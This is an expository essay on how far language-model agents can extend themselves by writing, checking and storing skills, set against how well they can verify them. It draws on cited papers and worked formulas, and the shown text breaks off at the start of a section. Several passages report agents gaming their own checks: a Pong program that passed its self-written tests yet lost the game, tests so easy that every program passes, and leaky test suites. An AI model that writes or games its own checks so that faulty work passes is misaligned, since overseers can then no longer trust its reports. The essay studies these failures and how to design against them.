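# The generation-verification gap as a limit on agents that build their own skills and tools

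## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A language-model agent is software in which a language model reads a task, picks an action such as a click or a shell command, receives the result and picks again. Many agents now also write things for their own later use, such as a function that searches a website, instructions for fixing a broken build, or a test that future code has to pass. One claim about these agents is that they can reliably keep only what they can check. An agent can easily write new procedures, but if it has no way to tell sound ones from faulty ones, it will accumulate both. Its ability to check procedures therefore limits how far it can extend its own abilities.

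The idea predates language models. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), stated it in general form in *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). His "Verification Principle" holds that an AI system can build up knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". His main example was chess. Many early chess programs relied on advice that programmers entered for each kind of position, but the rules interacted in unexpected ways and the programs came to need constant repair. Programs that searched ahead replaced them, because a program can use search to check for itself whether a move leads to a good position. Even Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess machine, could check only its moves and not the function that scored its positions, which people had tuned.

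### One function, from writing to reuse

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) presents a web agent that goes through the whole cycle. In the paper's worked example, the agent clicks "Marketing" on a test website, then "All Reviews", types "satisfied" into the search box, clicks "Search" and reports the answer, 2. A language model judges the task successful and condenses the steps into two Python functions. One of them, `search_reviews()`, searches the reviews for a given term.

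To decide whether to keep the function, the system runs the task again with the new functions in place of the original clicks. It first removes the last step, which reported "2", because replaying that step would produce the right answer even if the functions did nothing. The agent has to finish the task from whatever page the functions have brought it to. The system stores a new function if a model judges the rerun a success, the run calls at least one new function, and every such call changes the page. The agent can then choose `search_reviews()` as an action, just as it can choose to click or type, and later functions can call it as a step.

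A program can check two of those conditions directly from the browser session. A language model judges the remaining one, whether the task succeeded, and in this experiment it was the same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that had carried out the task and written the function.

A mistake at this point can spread. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that could see its old instructions when it wrote new ones. Faulty reasoning in an old instruction carried over into later ones, which might not mention where it came from. When the researchers deleted the original faulty instructions, they recovered only 17% of the lost performance.

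### The steps and their names

The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same throughout. The changes are in the material that the harness, the software around the model, makes available to it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, therefore treats the store of procedures as part of the agent's state, because changing the store changes how the same model acts later.

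The cycle begins when the agent proposes a procedure, usually by condensing a successful run or working out why one failed. It checks the procedure, then stores or discards it. On later tasks, it retrieves stored procedures that look relevant and reuses them, alone or as parts of something larger. It also repairs or removes procedures that have stopped working. For example, the web agent of Wang and colleagues had a sorting function that picked an option from a drop-down menu, which didn't work on Target's website because sorting there opens a sidebar. Repairs can also go wrong, and Li describes a system called PSN that undoes a rewrite if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

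A skill is a stored procedure (code, written instructions or both) that an agent can reuse on later tasks. *SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) divides a skill into four parts: a condition for when it applies, the procedure itself, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface for calling it. A tool, in the usual sense, comes from outside the agent. As Li notes, the same Python function can be either, and it counts as a skill if the agent itself proposes, checks and maintains it. The skill library is the store from which the agent retrieves skills.

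The verifier, or checker, is whatever determines whether an output is acceptable. It may be a model's judgement, a test suite, a simulator or a proof checker. The admission gate is the rule for using that verdict to decide what enters the library, and the same verdict can be used with quite different rules. Shang and colleagues let a skill through their first gate if the agent does no worse with it than without it, and through their second only if it strictly improves the measured performance of the whole set.

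A gate can err by false acceptance, when it passes a bad skill, or by false rejection, when it fails a good one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls a gate sound if it never falsely accepts a skill and complete if it never falsely rejects one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that rejects every skill is sound, but the agent then gains no new skills.

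An oracle is a check whose result an experiment treats as correct. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof checker Lean as an example. The paper contrasts Lean with "weak verifiers", such as language models acting as judges, which give noisy scores and often pass wrong answers.

The source of the check matters as much as its accuracy. In self-verification, the model that produced the output, or another copy of it, judges that output. An external check is one that the agent did not write and cannot alter, such as a hidden test or a game score. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models write both game-playing programs and the tests for them. GPT-5.5's program for the video game Pong ended with a perfect score on the model's own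 tests but lost the actual game by 21 points, the worst possible result.

Guo and colleagues conclude that self-improvement needs at least one acceptance signal outside the agent's control. This conflicts mostly in wording with Sutton, who wanted the system to verify for itself. Sutton objected to knowledge that a person has to inspect and correct, whereas the problem in the Pong case is a measure that the agent can rewrite. A game score avoids both problems. "What an agent can check" therefore has to include checks that it can run but did not write.

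### Why checking looks easier than producing

Much of the optimism about agents that judge their own work rests on an old intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Filling in a sudoku takes many tries, but checking a completed one only requires going through each row, column and box once. A computer may be unable to find the prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with a calculator program can multiply the proposed factors and compare the result. Lance Fortnow gives a bigger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, where the task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, but a program can check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs.

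The P versus NP question is whether every problem with a quick check also has a quick solution, and it remains open. Fortnow expects the answer to be no, but he points out that even if this were proved, programs could still work fine on the cases people care about. So even the most rigorous form of the intuition that checking is easier than solving is about families of problems, and it doesn't determine how well a given program will do on a particular case.

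Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists problems where checking and producing a solution take about equal work, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and others where checking is harder. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The balance can also shift if someone writes thorough test cases in advance, which make every later solution quick to check, though writing them is part of the work of checking.

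Even when a quick check exists, a particular language model may not carry it out when asked for a verdict. The model may produce a correct answer because its training data held many similar ones, yet still be a poor judge of a wrong answer that looks much the same. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found small models that solved a fair number of mathematics problems but gained nothing from sorting their own answers, under nearly every method of judging.

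A skill also differs from a filled sudoku, which can be inspected in full, because it is meant to work on tasks that have not come up yet. When `search_reviews()` passes its rerun, the agent has learned only that it works for one search term on one site. Sutton (2001) described this problem for knowledge in general. In his example, writing "there is a book on the table" takes a moment, but checking it involves everything one would see and feel on picking the book up. Voyager, an agent that builds a skill library while playing Minecraft, verifies that a new skill completes the task it was written for. Shang and colleagues object that it never checks whether the skill makes the agent do worse on other tasks.

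### Three meanings of one phrase

Writers use "generation-verification gap" in at least three senses, and two of these describe gaps in opposite directions. Sometimes the term means only the intuition above, that solving a problem is harder than checking a solution.

Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as a measured gain in answer quality. They sample many answers from a model, have a verifier score them, and keep those that score well. The gap is the average quality of the kept answers minus the average quality of all the sampled answers. A large gap is good, because it means the verifier's scores carry information about which answers are right. The gap can also be zero or negative.

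Saad-Falcon and colleagues, whose method Weaver combines several weak verifiers into a stronger one, define the gap as the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is right, minus the share for which the verifier picks a right answer. A large gap is bad under this definition, because the model produced correct answers that the verifier failed to select.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of 100 questions. Overall, 40% of its answers are right, and it answers 90 of the questions correctly at least once. A verifier then picks one answer per question.

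| | Mediocre verifier | Better verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all answers | 40% | 40% |
| Score of the verifier's picks | 60% | 75% |
| Questions with at least one right answer | 90% | 90% |
| Gain, as Song and colleagues define the gap | 20 points | 35 points |
| Shortfall, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it | 30 points | 15 points |

In this set-up the gain and the shortfall always add up to 50 points, because together they make up the distance between the model's average answer and its best one. A better verifier increases the gain and reduces the shortfall by the same amount. From here on, "generation-verification gap" means the gain, which is the rise in a model's average score when a verifier filters its outputs. When the same model generates and verifies, the gap measures how much the model can raise its average score by judging its own outputs.

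### What would have to be true

The claim as a whole is too loose to test, partly because of the word "stops". *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes making acceptable solutions easier to find from widening the range of tasks that a verifier can accept. In Lu's program-repair experiment, feedback from failed attempts reduced the number of calls to the verifier but left that range unchanged. An agent with a fixed checker can therefore keep getting faster for a long time, which is consistent with the claim.

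The first of the claim's three predictions is that bad skills enter libraries where checks are weak. Researchers can test this directly by comparing a gate's decisions with an oracle's and counting the false acceptances.

The second claim is that better checks yield better libraries. This does not necessarily follow, because an agent might store a hundred faulty skills and never retrieve one. The natural way for researchers to test the claim is to keep the model and the tasks fixed, change only the gate, and measure performance on new tasks. The test is often an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed.

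The third part of the claim is that self-extension succeeds mainly where checking is easy. Software often comes with tests that an agent can run after every edit. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite situation, in which an agent programs a robot arm to put a moka pot on a stove. The agent corrects its grasp, tries again from fifty starting states in simulation, sees the pot lift in most of them and stores a note on the fix. A successful lift doesn't show whether the pot will reach the burner and stand upright, and each check of that requires another trial. Comparisons across fields will be the hardest evidence to interpret, however. Wei argues that AI is easiest to train on tasks that are easy to verify. If so, models are already stronger in fields with easy checks before they write any skills, and success there may owe more to training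 than to any gate.

The rival view is that something other than checking is the first limit on the agent. The limit may be discovery, because a gate can reject a bad Pong program but cannot supply a good one that the agent never thinks of. It may be retrieval, since Li reports that picking the right skill from an unsorted library can get worse once the library holds tens to hundreds of skills. Or it may be the ability of the underlying model, as Song and colleagues suggest when they find that most models gain nothing from judging themselves on tasks beyond their own reasoning. Checking and retrieval overlap, because a gate that tests each new skill together with the rest of the library, like the second gate of Shang and colleagues, would keep out some of the skills that make retrieval fail. The cleanest way to separate the two views is to replace the agent's gate with an oracle and change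 nothing else. The agent should improve a good deal if checking was the limit, so if it barely improves, something else was limiting it.

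## What theory says a checker can and cannot give

An agent's gain from a better gate depends on how much bad work its current gate lets through. Song and colleagues define the quantities needed to work this out. Their utility function u gives the true worth of an answer y to a question x. On a mathematics problem, u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. J(f) is the average utility of the answers that a model f produces, so on such problems it is the model's accuracy.

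The model cannot look up u while it works. A verifier g stands in with a proxy score, written û_g(x, y), such as a mark from 1 to 10 from a language model acting as grader. A weight function w then turns scores into weights. The simplest is a cut-off, which gives weight 1 to answers at or above a certain score and 0 to the rest. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 again, gives the reweighted distribution f[w(û_g)]. With a cut-off, this is just the model's output after the verifier has thrown some of it away. In this notation, the generation-verification gap is

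gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement on that question, then averages the result over all questions. They make this adjustment because a model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point from any verifier, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle.

In their setting, the model next trains on the filtered answers so that it will produce such answers directly. If the trained model's average utility ends up within ε_update of the filtered average, then

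J(f_{t+1}) − J(f_t) ≥ gap(f_t, g) − ε_update

where t counts the rounds. A gap of 10 points and a training error of at most 2 points guarantee an improvement of at least 8. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so it doesn't predict that any particular model will improve. Its use is to separate the places where the process can break down.

Three conditions must hold for a model to improve by training on its own filtered answers. The answers must vary in quality, because otherwise the verifier has no better ones to select. The verifier's scores must help distinguish better answers from worse ones. Training must also reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. Song and colleagues warn that a trained model can even score above the filtered answers, for example because it has learned the answer format that a benchmark requires.

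### From model weights to a library

An agent that keeps its skills in files needs varied proposals and an informative checker just as much as a model in training does. The two differ in how faithfully they update, because saving a function to disk copies it exactly. But the saved function raises the agent's score only if the agent retrieves it for the right task and it still works then.

*Skill-V* (2026), a design for skill libraries, addresses both problems. It treats each skill as a versioned contract that later experience can refute, and it treats whether a skill applies to a task as a separate question from whether the two share a subject. The inequality still holds for a library if its last term covers all losses from bad retrieval, misapplied skills and stale skills. Song and colleagues note that training error is often small for a sufficiently capable model, but nothing comparable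 guarantees that a library's losses are small.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 40% of the skills an agent proposes are good, and its checker passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, the checker passes 32 of the 40 good skills and 18 of the 60 bad ones. The library then holds 50 skills, of which 64% are good. The gap is 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24. The largest possible gap is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so the relative gap is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40.

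A 64% chance that each skill is good becomes a problem when the agent combines skills. If a routine calls five skills from the library and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are good is 0.64⁵, or about 11%. The table shows the results for other checkers.

| Good skills passed | Bad skills passed | Good share of library | All five skills good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no checking) | 100% | 40% | 1% |
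| 50% | 50% | 40% | 1% |
| 80% | 30% | 64% | 11% |
| 100% | 30% | 69% | 16% |
| 80% | 2% | 96% | 83% |

Eliminating false rejection barely helps the routine, while cutting false acceptance from 30% to 2% makes it usable. False acceptance also seems to be the more common error in at least one real system. *OpenSkill* (2026) describes an agent that writes skills and its own tests for them. The agent's tests disagreed with the true tests in 33 cases, 25 of which were false acceptances. Some of these falsely accepted skills were largely correct but failed on a few edge cases. Five of the eight false rejections happened because the test-writing machinery broke down.

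A little algebra shows where the gain comes from. Let p be the share of proposals that are good, a the rate at which the checker passes good ones, and b the rate at which it passes bad ones. Then

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a equals b, the gap is zero, however strict or lenient the checker is. Such a checker makes the library smaller but no better, as the 50% row of the table shows. If b is larger than a, the checker makes the library worse. The gap is also zero when p is 0 or 1, so proposals must vary in quality for a checker to help. The same checker gives a worse library on harder tasks, where fewer proposals are good. If only 10% of proposals are good, a checker that passes 80% of good skills and 30% of bad ones produces a library that is 23% good.

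The 11% figure depends heavily on the assumption that skills fail independently. If the five skills in a routine were always either all good or all bad, the routine would be sound 64% of the time. Real libraries probably fall between these two cases, because skills that inherit the same faulty reasoning, like those Shang and colleagues traced, fail together. An agent can also test the finished routine, which gives it another chance to catch a bad part. The example shows how quickly errors can compound, but the exact figure would have to be measured in a real library.

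### More attempts and more judges

An agent with a mediocre checker might keep writing new versions of a skill until one passes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that with unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is right converges to the checker's precision, the share of the answers it accepts that are right. In the worked example, that is 64%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for the chance of success after a finite number of attempts, when the system picks at random among the accepted candidates. In the worked example, half of all proposals pass, so the chance of getting a good skill from N attempts is 0.64 × (1 − 0.5ᴺ). One attempt gives a 32% chance, because the checker accepts nothing half the time. Five attempts raise the chance to 62%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 64%. Iyengar reports a similar pattern in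 Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, while the accuracy from picking its most common answer stayed near 43%.

The other remedy is to ask the checker several times and take the majority verdict. If its errors were independent from one call to the next, three votes per skill would raise the good share of the library from 64% to 73%, and enough votes would bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. But a judge that accepts a plausible mistake once will tend to accept it again, and so will other judges. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

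More votes can then make matters worse. Suppose that every good skill has an 80% chance of passing each call, while half of the bad skills have a 60% chance and the other half never pass, which again averages 30% for bad skills. With a very large number of votes, all the good skills pass, but so do all the bad skills with a 60% chance. The good share of the library falls from 64% to 57%. Iyengar's general condition is that majority voting lowers precision when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so an agent's designer can't assume that extra votes will help or that they will hurt.

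### When the checker's verdicts train the model

The 64% ceiling applies to a filter that judges each item without changing it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces new answers in each round, the checker grades them, and training makes the better-graded ones more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model this process with a checker that makes mistakes. In their model, the checker's pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones determines the outcome. This difference, a − b in the formula above, is called Youden's index.

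If the index is above zero, wrong answers become less common in every round and eventually vanish, so noise slows training but doesn't worsen the final result. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards and saw the predicted reversal at zero. The checker in the worked example has an index of 0.5, so by this theory it could train a model to near perfection. But when it is used only once, to decide what enters a library, 36% of the resulting library is bad.

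The theory treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass. With a real test suite, a program with a bug that the tests never exercise passes every time and earns the same reward as a correct one, so training does not select against it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with real, incomplete test suites in three families of runs. As Rad and colleagues predict, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests did not grow in any of them. But it fell in only one, and in the other two it stayed flat even when training ran twice as long. Repeatedly re-checking a library with the same tests would presumably leave the same kind of undetected bugs in place.

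Rad and colleagues' theoretical model includes another limit that applies to every kind of gate. Training can only strengthen answers that the model being trained already produces occasionally. If it never produces a correct answer, no checker can reward one.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, ask how far a model can get when it is its own judge. They track two quantities. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about an answer it simply produces, and U_v is its average uncertainty about an answer it has selected from several attempts, partly by grading them. Lower is better for both, and U_v starts out lower. The difference between them, G = U_s − U_v, drives the improvement:

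dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

Here t is training time and α and β are constants. E grows with the gap, and Sun and colleagues approximate it as a straight line, E ≈ k(G − G_∞), where k is another constant and G_∞ is the gap that remains at the end. They assume that the solver learns faster than the verifier (α > β). Subtracting one equation from the other gives dG/dt = −(α − β)E. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially and both kinds of uncertainty level off:

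U_s(t) ≈ U_{s,∞} + C·exp(−k(α − β)t)

where C = α(G_0 − G_∞)/(α − β) is the total improvement and G_0 is the starting gap. Suppose, purely for illustration, that U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.6, that the solver learns twice as fast as the verifier, and that the gap closes completely. Both then end at 0.2. The solver overtakes the verifier's starting level because the verifier improves as well. If the verifier could not improve (β = 0), the solver would stop at 0.6, exactly where the verifier began.

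Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten rounds of training on small Phi and Llama models. For Phi-4-mini, the fits explain more than 90% of the variation, and its accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%. They call their approach phenomenological, meaning that the equations describe the pattern without deriving it from how networks learn. Many processes produce curves that level off, so the fit is also a weak test of the mechanism. Taken literally, the equations imply that if two models start out equally good at verifying, the one that is worse at solving ends up better, because its larger gap improves both abilities more. That seems unlikely to hold in general.

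Bringing in better answers from outside tests the role of checking more directly. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, this raised Phi-4-mini's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 3.4, compared with self-improvement alone. On the easier GSM8K problems, it made almost no difference to Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama's score by 0.8 points. DeepSeek's answers to those problems were hardly better, or slightly worse, than the ones the models selected themselves. The effects are small, but they fit the idea that outside help matters to the extent that it improves on the model's own selection.

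The plateau may also be at a wrong answer. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses models that retrain repeatedly on verifier-filtered data. The influence of the original data fades, and the model converges on what the paper calls the verifier's "knowledge center". This is the right answer if the verifier is unbiased, but retraining makes the model worse if the verifier is strongly biased.

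### What the visible evidence allows

The theories so far take the checker's error rates as given. Guo and colleagues derive a lower limit on those rates from the evidence that the agent can see. They compare two situations: the agent's latest change has made it worse, or it hasn't. Each produces a certain spread of visible evidence, such as test results and logs. The total variation distance, TV, measures how different the two spreads are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to the same observable event, so it is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the agent can always tell them apart. For any gate that relies only on this evidence,

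false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV

A gate accepts a change when the evidence falls in a certain set. A good change produces such evidence with probability 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a bad one with probability equal to the false acceptance rate. By definition, the difference between those probabilities can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the evidence from good changes and the evidence from bad ones, so the two error rates must add up to at least 1 − TV. This makes TV the highest Youden's index any gate can reach. The checker in the worked example has error rates of 20% and 30%, so it could exist only where TV is at least 0.5.

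If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them must be 0.4 or higher. Thinking harder about the same evidence can't lower this bound, because it covers every possible way of reading that evidence. An agent can also lower TV by writing tests so easy that every program passes, since good and bad changes then produce the same record. This is roughly what happened when GPT-5.5's losing Pong program got full marks on the model's own tests.

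The bound restricts only the sum of the two error rates, though, and an agent may care much more about one than the other. With TV at 0.2, the inequality allows a gate that falsely accepts 2% of bad changes if it also rejects 78% of good ones. That gate would keep only one in ten of the proposals in the worked example, but 88% of the library would be good. An agent that can easily write new proposals might gladly accept this rejection rate. Such a gate can exist only if the evidence includes signs that good changes show fairly often and bad ones hardly ever.

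Guo and colleagues present the bound as conditional. Self-generated evidence can still separate good changes from bad ones very well when it is a crash or a real game score that the agent obtains by running its own code. An outside check helps only if it makes the two situations easier to tell apart. The inequality doesn't supply a value for TV, so it can't predict a particular agent's error rate, but it does show that a designer who wants fewer errors of both kinds will eventually need better evidence.

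### Perfect gates and misleading scores

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can be both sound and complete for every possible program, however much evidence it has. Their proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself and then makes the verdict wrong. The program performs no better than the old one if the gate accepts it, but would have been an improvement if the gate rejects it. The result also holds for gates that give random verdicts. Hiding the gate stops an agent from building this program, but the program still exists.

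This result matters less for working agents than it might seem, because it rules out only a guarantee that covers all programs and doesn't establish how often a gate errs on the ones an agent actually writes. The construction also fails once the gate tests programs under a time limit, because running the gate takes longer than the limit allows. Moser and colleagues show that with time limits and a finite list of proposals, a gate can test every proposal and always be right about the score it measures.

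The other example needs neither trickery nor self-reference, and is more worrying in practice. A program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the gate's time limit, so its measured score is 0 while its true score is 10. The next version solves one task within the limit but can no longer solve another. The gate accepts the change because the measured score rises to 1, even though the true score drops to 9. After five such rounds both scores are 5, so the program has lost half of its ability even though every measurement was correct. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would expose the loss.

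Repeated use can weaken a hidden test too. In Lu's example, the test is one task drawn secretly from N, and each candidate solves a different one of the N tasks. With 100 tasks, any single candidate has a 1% chance of passing, but an agent that submits all 100 in turn is certain to pass once, even though it sees only the verdicts and never the test. Lu's remedy is to set an error budget for the whole run and use fresh test cases for each check. With M checks and a total risk of 5%, each check may carry a risk of only 5% divided by M. Lu points out that the hidden audit of Guo and colleagues also needs an argument of this kind, because it is applied to many proposals in a row.

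### Faster search and wider reach

Even if a gate never errs, passing it does not show what the agent has gained. The agent may search faster, or there may be more tasks for which it could produce an accepted solution, and these gains can look the same on a benchmark. To distinguish them, Lu defines an agent's native reach as the set of tasks for which some solution would be accepted under its default permissions, and its closure frontier as the larger set for which some solution would be accepted under any permissions its set-up allows.

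Lu's experiment uses small logic programs with eight true-or-false inputs. Seven operators, arranged in a tree, combine the inputs into one output, and each operator is AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). All seven start as AND, and the task is to change them until the program matches a target on all 256 combinations of input values. Such programs can match 3⁷ = 2,187 different targets.

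Two search procedures submit candidates to the checker in the same fixed order. In the second, whenever a candidate fails, the checker also returns an input that the candidate got wrong and the correct output. The procedure remembers these examples and skips every later candidate that gets any of them wrong. Both procedures found a solution for all 2,187 targets, but the first needed 1,094 checker calls on average and the second needed 10.42. These counts exclude the work of comparing candidates with the remembered examples, so total computing time did not fall nearly as much.

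Changing the permissions has a different effect. If the harness allows edits only to the four operators at the bottom of the tree, the agent can reach 3⁴ = 81 targets. It cannot reach the target "the first four inputs are all true, or the last four are all true". When the first four inputs are true and the rest are false, the target output is true. But AND, OR and XOR all give false when both of their inputs are false, so the right half of the tree gives false whatever its operators are, and an AND at the top then makes the whole output false. No search over the allowed edits can therefore find a correct program. Once the harness allows the agent to change the top operator to OR, a correct program exists and the checker accepts it.

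By this standard, many self-written skills speed up search or make permitted actions routine without extending what the agent can do in principle. For example, the function `search_reviews()` in Wang and colleagues' web agent only bundles clicks and typing that the agent could already perform. A skill would extend what the agent can do if it came with something the old set-up excluded, such as access to a new tool.

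Lu's experiment involved no language model, and its checker tested every possible input, which is almost never possible in real software projects. The experiment shows that the distinction is real, but not how often working agents reach their frontier. The call counts also suggest that the frontier may matter less than speed for an agent that can make only a limited number of calls. The guided search never needed more than 35 calls. A blind search that stopped after 35 calls would have solved only 1.6% of the targets, although both searches had the same frontier.

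## Experiments on models judging their own answers

Early self-correction methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, fed a model its own earlier output and had it try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) then cast doubt on this approach. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) summarise both papers as showing that language models rarely fix their own reasoning errors without outside feedback.

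The conclusion of Huang and colleagues still holds for at least some newer models that have had no special training in checking. Wu and Raghunathan had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, check and revise its answers to hard science questions. Accuracy went from 1.5% to 2.1% on questions it had failed in every trial attempt, and from 11.5% to 11.4% on slightly easier ones. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites two later findings that help explain such results: a model's checks of its own work mostly confirm it, and its errors overlap with those of judges from the same model family. Newer experiments also partly answer the question in the title of Kamoi and colleagues' survey. They found gains from using larger models, from training a model specifically to check, and from giving it evidence to check against.

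### Sorting 128 answers

Self-correction requires a model to spot an error and then repair it. Song and colleagues tested only the ability to spot errors. They measured each model's generation-verification gap by having it answer every question 128 times and judge each answer once. The questions came from GSM8K (1,320 grade-school word problems) and MATH (5,000 harder problems).

The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. All were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Song and colleagues chose base models because later training can include self-improvement, which would confound the measurement.

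The experiments compared three ways of judging. In multiple choice, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the answer's score is the probability the model gives to "Correct". In chain-of-thought judging, the model writes a justification of up to 50 words and then gives a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs, and the one it prefers advances to the next round. The table shows some of the results on GSM8K, in percentage points gained.

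| Model | Accuracy before sorting | Multiple choice, best fifth kept | Marks of 8 or more kept | Tournament, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | +2.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | +7.4 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 71.7% | +6.8 | +2.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.2 |

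No single method raised any model's score by more than 8 points. Song and colleagues' general finding that small models gain nothing largely holds here for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. With multiple choice, however, Llama-2 7B gained up to 2.3 points and Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6. Both gained less than a point when they had to write out reasons.

Bad verdicts can hurt larger models too. Multiple-choice judging lowered Qwen-1.5 14B's score by more than 5 points, whereas chain-of-thought judging improved the scores of every medium-sized and large model. The models also rated their own answers highly, and their most common rating was 10 out of 10.

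Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap grew with scale when measured relative to the room left for improvement, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. With chain-of-thought scoring, the relative gap rose from 1.6% for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 14.3% for the largest, and from 0.4% to 12.2% in the Llama-2 family. In Qwen-1.5, however, it dipped between the 4B and 7B models. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training.

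It is doubtful that the trend extends to the models agents use, which have had further training to follow instructions. When Song and colleagues repeated part of the study on such models, the trend disappeared in two Qwen families. It held in Llama-2-Chat, but that family has only three models.

The experiments also paired different models as solver and judge. A stronger judge widened the gap, and a stronger solver narrowed it, because a strong solver's errors are harder to detect. As a model that judges itself grows, it gets better at judging, but its own errors also become harder to detect.

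Asking a model for more verdicts of the same kind may add little. In a small test, Song and colleagues had models judge the same answer 64 times, and the larger models nearly always repeated their verdict. Verdicts from different judging methods overlapped much less. For Qwen-2 1.5B, filtering answers by multiple-choice verdicts gave a gain of 5.3 points and filtering by chain-of-thought scores gave 2.8, but keeping only the answers that passed both gave 7.7.

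### Trivia, sudoku and repeated rounds

On some tasks, the models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions correctly, and sorting its answers added at most 0.3 points. No model in the study gained a full point on these questions. Song and colleagues suggest that producing a fact and checking it both depend on whether the model learned the fact in training, so the check adds little. However, they used only multiple-choice judging here, and a better method might have shown a larger gain.

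The sudoku results are more surprising, because a completed grid is easy to check. The test used 288 four-by-four puzzles, and the models could reason in writing when solving and when checking. Sorting Qwen-2 72B's answers using its own checks raised its accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%, and Llama-3.1 70B went from 1.7% to 7.2%. Most other models gained little or nothing, and Llama-2 70B rejected nearly all of its few correct solutions.

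Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked sudoku, though they offer this only as an explanation after the fact. A short program could check every one of these puzzles without error, but most of the models could not do so reliably in words.

The gains also ran out quickly when Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers the models had kept, then repeated the process. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On MATH, it took four rounds. Over the rounds, a model became more likely to be right on a single attempt but, as its answers became less diverse, less likely to be right at least once in many attempts.

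A follow-up experiment suggests that bad verdicts caused this loss. Diversity no longer fell when Song and colleagues replaced the 7B model's verdicts with the correct ones, but it still fell when they used the 72B model's verdicts instead. An imperfect judge repeatedly approves certain wrong answers, and training then concentrates the model's output on those answers. An agent that stores skills in files doesn't retrain its model, so its gains may not run out at the same point. But it could similarly fill its library with the same approved mistake.

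### Own verdicts against an answer key

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much better models do when trained with a perfect judge, which the measurements above do not show. They trained newer, instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models on the models' own verdicts, then ran the same training with an answer key instead.

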